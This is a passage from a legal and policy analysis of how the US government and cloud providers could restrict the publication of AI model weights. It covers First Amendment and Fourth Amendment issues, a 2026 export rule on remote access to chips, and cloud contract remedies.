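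Courts faced a similar dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post the source code of an encryption program and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did when run.

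The choice of category largely determines how hard a ban would be to defend:

| How a court might treat publishing weights | What the government must show | Prospects for a ban above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conduct | A rational reason | Very good |
| Conduct or code that is partly expressive | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no more restriction than that interest requires | Uncertain |
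| Pure speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Poor without strong evidence of grave danger |

The middle row seems most likely, given how courts have treated code. Its test comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, which FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains. David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished destroying the card, regardless of his message.

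A ban on open release could satisfy most of this test. Preventing biological attacks is a substantial interest and is unrelated to suppressing opinions. It would be harder to show that the ban restricts no more than necessary, because a compute threshold would cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous small ones. The government could instead base the rule on tests of what each model can do, which would fit the danger better. But courts might then apply a stricter test, because a rule that depends on what information a model can give its users looks more like a rule about content.

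### Asking permission before publishing

A licensing system also raises the problem of prior restraint, which is when the government blocks speech in advance. US courts are very reluctant to allow this and usually prefer the government to punish unlawful speech afterwards. But punishing someone after they release weights would come too late to recover the file.

The closest parallel is probably the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article because of the danger, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court might likewise block the release of one exceptionally dangerous model, but the justification would disappear if a foreign developer published an equivalent.

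Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because a system with those protections is more likely to survive whichever way the courts decide. Without them, one adverse ruling could leave the government with no working system just when it wanted to stop a release.

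Such protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set rules for a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. The board had to decide within a short fixed period. If it wanted to ban a film, it had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule quickly. A licensing office for weights might similarly have 30 days to test a model, after which it would have to either allow publication or ask a judge to block it.

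The June letter had none of these features. Commerce gave few reasons and did not need a judge's approval. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, although companies can still argue that an order exceeds the law or violates the Constitution. A licensing system with those features would therefore probably need new legislation. Judges would also have to assess secret evidence about weapons and hacking within weeks, which they are not well equipped to do.

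### A ban, a condition or a promise

A direct ban would cover every developer under US jurisdiction, including one that trained its model on chips it already owned. It would also be subject to full constitutional scrutiny. The government could try to reduce the legal risk by making the restriction a condition of something the developer wants, or by leaving it to private contracts.

In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded program. By that reasoning, an agency that gives researchers free computing time could probably forbid them to publish weights trained on those machines. It would have much more trouble defending a condition that covered every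 model the laboratory trained elsewhere.

The government has also enforced agreements that restrict what people publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writings for review but published a book without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the agreement and let the government take his profits. But Snepp had been trusted with government secrets, while a developer's weights are its own work, so the case gives less support for restricting weights than it first appears to.

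Chip licenses are a different kind of benefit because they give the buyer only permission to make a purchase, and a court might treat a condition on that permission as equivalent to a ban. The issue will rarely arise for US developers, because chip sales within the country ordinarily need no license. Foreign buyers have a weaker case because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese cloud company could therefore hardly object on free speech grounds if BIS read the H200 promise about weights to cover open release. American users might claim a right to receive what foreigners publish, which the Court has recognized for mail from abroad, but their claim would be less direct.

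A developer's private promise not to publish its weights raises the fewest constitutional problems, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not companies. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a source confidentiality and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from his claim for damages, since the law on keeping promises applies to everyone. If a developer made such a promise to a cloud provider, contract law would determine what the provider could recover for a breach.

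A promise not to publish weights is easier to challenge in court if the government is behind it. The Supreme Court ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. If Commerce hinted that cloud providers would get their export licenses sooner by adding a no-publication clause, a developer could sue. If Congress required the clause by law, courts would probably treat it much like a direct ban. The clause is legally safest when providers adopt it for their own reasons, but they have few commercial reasons to do so.

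### Inspecting customers' data

Enforcing any of these restrictions may require inspecting what a developer does on rented machines. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that this can violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches. A cloud provider can search its own systems for its own purposes, but if it searches mainly to help the government, or because a law compels it to, courts may treat it as the government's agent.

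Lu draws on cases about images of child abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look. A federal appeals court held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it scanned its users' files, because it had chosen to do so. Lu thinks the 2024 Commerce proposal would be upheld for a similar reason, since it required providers to report foreign training runs they knew about but did not order them to search. A rule that made providers open customers' training data would be harder to defend, because providers don't do this now and could hardly claim to be doing it for business reasons.

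Automated checks could raise Fourth Amendment problems even when a provider runs them voluntarily. If a classifier flags a job as a possible frontier training run and an official then opens the files without a warrant, the official sees more than the provider did. In the child abuse cases, two appeals courts found that opening flagged files went beyond the provider's private search, while two others allowed the government to open them.

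Customers strengthen their claim to privacy by encrypting their data or using protected hardware that the provider cannot see into. Lu compares this to locking a container and argues that courts should respect it, especially since the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, and the question is still open. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech.

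The best reply is that a regulator can do much of its work without seeing the contents. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for business records they hand over to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu accepts that chip use and similar billing data probably count as such records. They can show whether a customer had enough computing power to train a model above a threshold, and anyone online can see an open release. The Fourth Amendment is a bigger obstacle to checking for secret copies or poor security.

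For those checks, the provider could ask for consent in the contract. Courts disagree about whether accepting terms of service counts as consent to a search, but their cases mostly involve individuals who clicked through standard terms. A frontier developer has lawyers who will read and negotiate an audit clause, so its consent should carry more weight. That argument is weaker if the government makes every provider demand the same clause, because the developer then has no real alternative, though the government could still get a warrant.

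Reporting duties raise a separate First Amendment issue because they compel companies to speak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) covers a March ruling against Elon Musk's xAI, in which a federal judge found that California could probably require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data because the information helps customers choose between products. That reasoning would not fully protect a requirement to report confidentially to BIS, since confidential reports don't help customers choose. Lu expects courts to accept requirements to report plain facts, such as when a training run took place and how much computing power it used. She sees more risk in requiring a provider to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously, because that would compel the provider to give an opinion.

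## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who train large models, but it never adopted the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, introduced a similar check through chip sales. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center outside the United States must now find out who rents them, and needs a license if Chinese companies will get more than a modest amount of computing power. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the agency takes comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

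The rule matters for weight-release conditions because it puts duties on data centers after they have bought their chips and creates new licenses to which BIS could attach such conditions. BIS's explanation of the rule may also affect which companies a developer can give a finished model to. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the law firms' lists of its main changes mention a duty to secure weights or keep them private.

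### The rental gap

Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies based in China and to those companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement remained in force after the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) reports. But a Chinese company could apparently rent the same chips in a third country.

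Many Chinese companies rented computing capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centers there to supply computing power to China.

BIS announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's stated aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

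### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, concerns companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country (one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran). A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, these companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the performance ratings of the chips in a group.

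The section covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also covers foreign-made equipment that contains the chips, however small the American share of its value.

The rule applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, including those owned by American companies. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule doesn't cover computing power rented from a US facility, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company that would need a licensed supplier to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering section 744.24.

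Several sites count as one if they are "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold. But if the two sites work as a single pool, their total of about 15.8 million TPP is over it.

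It is less clear how the rule applies when a customer rents from two unrelated operators and connects the machines itself. BIS could argue that the customer has linked the sites, but the operators might not know about each other.

The count also appears to combine different customers' access. WilmerHale describes it as the access that restricted companies receive at a data center or group of linked data centers. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put their data center over the threshold, even though none could train a large model.

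BIS reviews applications case by case. It has not announced a presumption of denial like the one the AI Diffusion Rule set for many transfers of weights. None of the EAR's license exceptions apply.

The rule exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online store uses to choose which products to show. The system may only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips abroad for this purpose. If it also used them for a chatbot that wrote answers to shoppers' questions, it would lose the exemption, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

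### A threshold of 758 chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed 12 million. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, with 72 chips in each, also exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice that much TPP every year without a license.

At the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers and the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 758 chips would perform:

758 × (0.989 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 million seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days

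That is about 1/43 of 10^26 operations, the usual US threshold for a frontier model. A company that stayed just under the limit would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations on the same chips, or more than five years if it used 8-bit numbers.

BIS set the limit low enough to cover many customers who use far less compute than training a frontier model requires. It wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can serve many users with a few hundred chips. A low limit also makes it harder to divide a large training run among providers. To complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, a Chinese developer would need about 43 separate data centers, each just below the threshold, and would have to coordinate training among them without making them "linked."

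A smaller model can still be dangerous. In 90 days, a company just below the threshold could perform at least 20 times as many operations as were used to train AlphaFold 2. It could then publish the resulting model, and section 744.24 would not apply to its data center.

The limit measures how much computing power customers can use at one time, whereas a 10^26 threshold measures how much computation went into a particular model. A data center can check the limit from its own records. BIS avoided having to work out which operations produced which model, but as a result the rule cannot distinguish a customer training one large model from one running fifty small ones.

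### Duties after the sale

Under the new rule, a data center may need a license years after its chips arrived, even if the chips have not moved or changed owners. This is because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR already defined to include a change in how someone uses an item within the same foreign country.

For example, suppose a Thai company buys 5,000 H100s in December 2026, with the required license, to serve local banks. If it wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer in 2028, it would first need a new license. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies even to a holder of the chips that took no part in the original sale, so selling the data center would not remove it.

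| Event | Who needs a license | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go to a data center that serves restricted companies above the threshold, or will do so | The supplier | Before shipment |
| An existing data center starts such a service | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer | Before the service begins |
| A data center already provided such a service before November 19, 2026, and wants to continue | The data center | February 17, 2027 (90 days after the rule took effect) |

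A data center that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions." An operator with existing Chinese customers must therefore get a license in time, reduce the service, or risk losing its supply of new chips.

When suppliers ship without a license, they must tell the recipient that it will need permission to change to a restricted use later, according to National Law Review. They must also tell it to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers.

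A supplier must also collect information about how the data center checks its customers. These checks must establish whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS included control so that a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a foreign subsidiary.

If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. A data center with no Chinese customers could therefore lose a delivery because it kept poor records. The presumption makes the rule easier to enforce, since BIS does not have to prove who used the machines when the operator will not say.

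The presumption works less well against operators that give false answers or whose customers use convincing shell companies. BIS also depends on foreign governments to let it investigate. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system.

### Customers who train models for someone else

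Section 744.24 applies when a data center provides computing power "to or for" a restricted company. BIS interprets "for" broadly in the preamble, the explanation it published with the rule. Holland & Knight quotes a passage that includes a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company." SI means "super intelligence," the term a recent executive order substituted for artificial intelligence.

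This passage could restrict transfers of finished weights. Suppose a Japanese developer rents 5,000 H100s from a data center in Malaysia, trains a model and sells a copy of the weights to a bank in Shanghai. Under BIS's reading, the data center may be providing computing power for the bank. If the chip supplier has reason to know about the sale, it may need a license for its next shipment to that data center.

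Section 744.24 would not require the Japanese developer to get a license to sell its model. But the data center has a good reason to ask its customers where their models will go, and to restrict such sales in its contracts. A chip control could therefore lead a compute provider to impose a weight-release condition that BIS did not write.

The passage does not make clear whether BIS would count all 5,000 chips or only those that trained the model the bank bought. It is also unclear whether "providing" a model includes selling online access to it, which the AI Diffusion Rule had left free of new restrictions. And a developer could train its model, stop renting the machines and find a Chinese buyer a year later. By then the data center would no longer be supplying the developer with computing power, so it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a license.

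The rule is harder to apply to open release. If the Japanese developer publishes its weights and the Shanghai bank downloads them, the developer has arguably provided a model to a D:5 company. Neither BIS nor any law firm appears to have publicly addressed whether this counts.

A broad reading has some support. A developer that puts its model on a public website knows that Chinese companies will download it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, so the agency does not always require delivery to a named recipient. As with the H200 promise, the EAR's exclusion for published software would not settle the question, because BIS would be controlling the chips.

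The narrower reading is still more convincing. BIS was explaining when someone uses computing power *for* a restricted company, which suggests a relationship with that company. A developer that publishes a model for everyone has not trained it for a bank in Shanghai in any ordinary sense. The broad reading could also require a license for any foreign data center that rented 758 H100s to a developer of open models. BIS would probably have announced so large a change, especially after protecting publication in the AI Diffusion Rule.

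If the narrow reading is right, the Japanese developer could cause a licensing problem by selling its model to one Chinese bank, but not by publishing it for every company in China to use. Data center operators and developers could ask BIS during the comment period to clarify which reading applies. Until BIS does, a cautious operator might ask customers whether they plan to publish, but it would have little basis for refusing those who do.

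### Where BIS could add a condition on weights

The new rule removed more regulation of weights than it added. It repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad, and the program for validated data centers, including that program's security requirements.

BIS could restore some of those duties through individual licenses. Because it reviews each application separately, it can ask an operator to accept conditions before approving a service for Chinese customers. A condition might read: "The licensee shall provide access only to customers who have agreed in writing not to transfer weights trained on these chips to any party not named in the license." BIS could also require encryption or reports of suspected theft, or ban open release of the weights.

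In its January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, BIS required sellers to supply assurances about the buyer's remote customers and about transfers of weights. BIS could adapt those terms for a data center in Malaysia that rents chips to the same customers.

The new licenses would also suit such a condition better than ordinary chip licenses do, because the duty would not have to pass down from a chip seller. A data center operator that applies to start or continue a service would hold the license itself and would already have a contract with the developer. BIS could punish the operator directly for leaving the term out of that contract or for ignoring a known breach.

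BIS could first impose weight-release conditions through the licenses that existing services must obtain by February 17, 2027. Operators with existing Chinese customers would have to stop or reduce a profitable service if BIS refused them a license, so they have a strong incentive to accept its terms. But a customer that publishes its models to win users, such as a Chinese developer, might decide that the computing power is not worth a ban on publication.

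BIS would also have to decide what to require of such a developer. Keeping a Chinese model private would make it harder for criminals and other governments to get, but the Chinese state could still obtain it. Open release would at least let American researchers examine the model. A ban on transfers to military users would fit the rule's stated purpose more closely than a ban on publication, though compliance would be harder to check.

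Any condition attached under section 744.24 would not apply to most developers. BIS has no reason to require a license when a French company trains a model for its own use in a Norwegian data center, however many chips the company rents. But the rule could let BIS cover more developers who use data centers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Suppliers now need a license for chips going to those countries regardless of who will rent them, unless the recipient is based in the United States or has an American parent. BIS could attach a condition to those licenses that covered every customer of a Malaysian-owned data center, including the French developer. The developer could avoid the condition by moving to an American-owned data center nearby.

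BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that specified items will serve the restricted use. It could use such a letter to require a license for a particular data center, but the risk has to be that the data center will provide computing power to restricted companies. A plan to publish weights would not be enough on its own unless BIS adopted the broad reading of "providing."

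### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS's earlier advice that companies could rent out computing power without a license dates from a January 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley. BIS's reasoning, quoted by WilmerHale, was that a provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The customer sends in a job and receives the results while the chips stay where they are.

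BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

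WilmerHale sees this history as a weakness in the new rule. If BIS needed a new statute to control remote access, it could not create the same power by regulation, so a company could argue in court that the rule exceeds what Congress authorized.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls." In form, section 744.24 requires a license to send or transfer hardware when the supplier knows about a particular use; it does not regulate cloud services. Export law has long restricted goods on that basis. For example, a company may need a license to export an ordinary pump if it knows the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons, but that requirement regulates the export of the pump, not the manufacture of chemicals.

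This answer is strong for new shipments, because chips cross a border and the supplier can ask about their use beforehand. It is reasonable for a later change of use, which the EAR's definition of a transfer already covers. It is much weaker for a data center that was serving Chinese customers before November 19 and continues to do so, because the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these operators would violate without a license.

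BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rule, which required a license for chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country, always covered some rentals. On this reading, a supplier needed a license if a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the data center's computing power. BIS advised companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves.

The old requirement and the new one cover different cases. The examples below assume a single Chinese customer renting H100s.

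| Chips in the data center | Chips the customer rents | Share of the total | 2023 requirement, as BIS now reads it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | Applies | Exceeded |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | Does not apply | Exceeded |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | Applies | Not exceeded |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | Does not apply | Not exceeded |

Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that companies had been violating a prohibition nobody told them about. BIS has a fair argument when an operator buys chips solely to rent them to one Chinese company, because the operator is then close to acting as that company's purchasing agent. The 50% line is much harder to derive from the words "for an entity," and companies could reasonably have relied on advice that rentals were outside the EAR.

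If a court found that BIS could not require licenses for existing services, the conditions in those licenses, including any on weights, would probably fail too. BIS could still attach conditions to licenses for new chips, which data centers need every few years to remain competitive. An operator that won such a case would keep its current customers but might have to accept BIS's terms when it next wanted to expand.

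## Cloud contracts and what a provider can enforce

A weight-release condition reaches the developer through a contract with its compute provider, whether the condition starts in an export license or in the cloud company's own policy. At least one such contract, between OpenAI and Microsoft, limited which model weights OpenAI could publish. The European Union, by contrast, has awarded supercomputer time to a developer that must publish its model. Neither arrangement has led to a public dispute over weights, so the best evidence of how a provider enforces its terms is Microsoft's decision to cut off part of the Israeli military from its cloud.

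### The open-weight term between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies had already dropped that exclusivity by the time they signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI may now release open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria," according to the companies' joint summary of the agreement (OpenAI, 2025).

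The summary does not state the criteria, who applies them, or what happens if OpenAI publishes a model that fails them. The criteria make more commercial sense as a maximum level of capability, although saying that a model meets capability criteria ordinarily suggests a minimum. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models at the time, and OpenAI could sell API access only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. If OpenAI had published the weights of its best model, Amazon could have hosted the same model without paying anyone. A cap on the capability of published models would have protected Microsoft's exclusivity, whether or not it also improved public safety.

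The word "now" implies that the earlier contract restricted open release. Yet OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, almost three months before the new agreement. Microsoft may have consented to that release separately.

The term is not quite a weight-release condition. It was part of a larger deal that included Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, its license to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The summary does not link open releases to the supply of computing power, so OpenAI might have lost money or legal rights over a breach without losing any computing power.

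Two other parts of the agreement would be useful in a weight-release condition. If OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent expert panel must verify the claim, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on it. A similar panel could decide whether a model is too capable to publish, since neither a cloud company nor its customer can judge that impartially. The agreement also set compute thresholds for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. This shows that a private contract can include compute thresholds, although these limited the provider and not the developer.

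The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. In the new public summary, Microsoft (2026) wrote that its license is now non-exclusive and that OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud. The summary doesn't mention open weights, so the term may still apply, or may have been changed or removed. Microsoft has less reason to insist on it now that other clouds can sell the same models. But Microsoft still receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and a free model that replaced paid ones could reduce that income.

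Microsoft's hold on OpenAI had weakened as other suppliers offered more computing power. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Quartz (2026) cites earlier press reports that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud deal. Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, but it accepted a looser contract instead of suing.

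### Awards that require publication

Some public bodies give away computing time on condition that the recipient publishes its model. In February 2026, the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with EuroHPC, the EU body that funds shared supercomputers. The winner would train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (weights) and would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

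Cineca, an Italian supercomputing center, gave the clearest account of the terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The model had to align fully with "Open Science principles (including open weights and architecture)." A private company under EU control had to lead each bid, and applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. In June, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission promised an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

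The European Commission's launch notice was less strict. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the challenge was "expected to deliver open models." None of these announcements specifies a license for the weights, a deadline for publishing them, or a penalty for keeping them private. The license matters because a developer can publish weights and still forbid commercial use.

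An earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, gave its winners more choice. They shared 8 million chip-hours on two supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, according to LUMI's website. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that winners then had to either release their models under an open-source license for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner could therefore have published its findings without releasing its weights.

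These awards are small compared with frontier training runs. The earlier winners received 8 million chip-hours, on chips slower than H100s, while a run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million H100-hours. A British program, the *Open-Source AI Builder Pack*, offers hackathon teams 10,000 to 20,000 chip-hours each to build open-source tools. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is more ambitious, but its announcements don't specify how much training compute it will provide.

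A duty to publish weights is much easier to enforce than a duty to keep them private, because a court cannot make a published file secret again. With a duty to publish, the funder can see whether the file is online. If the developer misses the deadline, a court can order it to publish, and the public still gets most of what the funder paid for.

The two duties could also conflict. Some EuroHPC supercomputers use Nvidia chips. If the US government required buyers of such chips to forbid open release above a threshold, a developer that won computing time on one of these machines might have to break either its award agreement or the American condition.

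### What standard cloud terms require

Most cloud customers accept the provider's standard terms, which mainly list forbidden uses. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Azure customers must follow responsible AI practices, such as human oversight and access controls, and may not use the service for mass surveillance of civilians. The summary mentions no duty to secure model weights or keep them private. The rule on access controls might cover a developer that stored a dangerous model carelessly, but it would be a weak basis for punishing one that published its model on purpose.

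AWS and Google Cloud also publish acceptable-use policies, aimed at abuses such as fraud and attacks on other computers. At least one case suggests that AWS did not regard open release as abuse. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon 180B model on AWS and published the weights in 2023. Amazon then offered the model to its customers. However, frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which could include unpublished terms on weights.

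Audit rights in cloud contracts commonly let the customer inspect the provider, and banks and other regulated customers insist on them. A provider that inspected its customers would weaken the confidentiality it sells.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure in 2022. Employees and journalists soon asked Microsoft about its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, the company announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft (2025) added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

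On August 6, the Guardian and two partner outlets described the phone archive in detail. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries a later Guardian report, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a data center in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Fifty days after the first article, on September 25, it disabled some of the ministry's services.

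The investigators examined only Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and did not open the customer's files. The records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the Guardian's sources had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

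Microsoft's first review found nothing, and its second found the problem only after journalists had supplied precise allegations. A developer that secretly gave away a copy of its weights might leave no comparable evidence in its billing records, and a whistleblower might not come forward for a long time.

Microsoft's own staff may also have been an obstacle. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* cites a Globes report that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. Sales staff who depend on one large customer have little incentive to report it, and the same is true of staff who rent clusters to AI developers.

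The customer lost specified storage and AI subscriptions. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and a critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the "vast majority" of the military's contract remained intact. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF pointed out that Microsoft had still not explained exactly which services it had stopped.

Unit 8200 appears to have kept its data. According to the Guardian's sources, it moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said that the unit had backed up the data before the cutoff and that military operations had suffered no damage. Those officials had a reason to play down any loss, but the early transfer makes their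 claim about the data plausible.

Moving a model would be far easier. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which would transfer in about two and a half minutes at the average speed needed to move 8,000 terabytes in a week. A developer that heard about an investigation, perhaps from the provider's own questions, could move its weights elsewhere the same day.

Still, Microsoft acted against a powerful state customer without going to court. It relied on its standard terms, told the ministry which services it was disabling, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate. A provider could follow the same procedure against a developer that broke a weight-release condition. Microsoft has since begun tightening its reviews before signing national security contracts, when refusing a customer is easiest.

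### Remedies before and after release

While a model is in training, the provider can stop the machines. A developer using 32,500 H100s would then have to find as many elsewhere at short notice and might lose months to its competitors. But the developer cannot break a ban on publication until there is a model to publish, so at this stage the provider can suspend service only for other breaches, such as refusing an audit, failing a security inspection, or announcing a plan to publish in defiance of the contract.

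A suspended developer may not have to start again, either. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If the developer has downloaded the checkpoint from day 60 of a 90-day run, it can finish in 30 days on comparable machines. The threat of suspension is therefore strongest early in the run, when the most training remains to be done.

When training ends, the provider could withhold the final checkpoint. The contract would require the developer to keep its weights in storage that the provider controls, and the provider would release the file only after the developer had undergone a security inspection or paid a deposit. The provider would also have to withhold late checkpoints, because a version saved near the end of training, such as on day 88, is nearly as good as the finished model. It could hold them back by limiting the speed of outgoing connections,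 as the AI Diffusion Rule would have required for validated data centers.

The strictest condition would keep the model's weights on the provider's machines. The developer could sell access to the model but could not download the weights, so it could not publish them. This would work better than any penalty because it would prevent the breach. But few developers would agree to it, because it would tie their main product to one supplier and leave them unable to switch if that supplier raised its prices. It could also conflict with the EU's Data Act, which gives cloud customers a right to move their data to another provider.

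If the developer has the weights file and the provider learns that the developer is about to publish it, the provider can ask a court for an injunction forbidding publication. The court has to issue the injunction before the upload. Afterwards, the provider can sue for damages, but ordinarily only for its own loss, which may be close to zero.

The parties could instead fix the sum in advance in a liquidated damages clause. US courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and reject it if the sum is a punishment. A provider that lost nothing from an open release would have trouble justifying $100 million.

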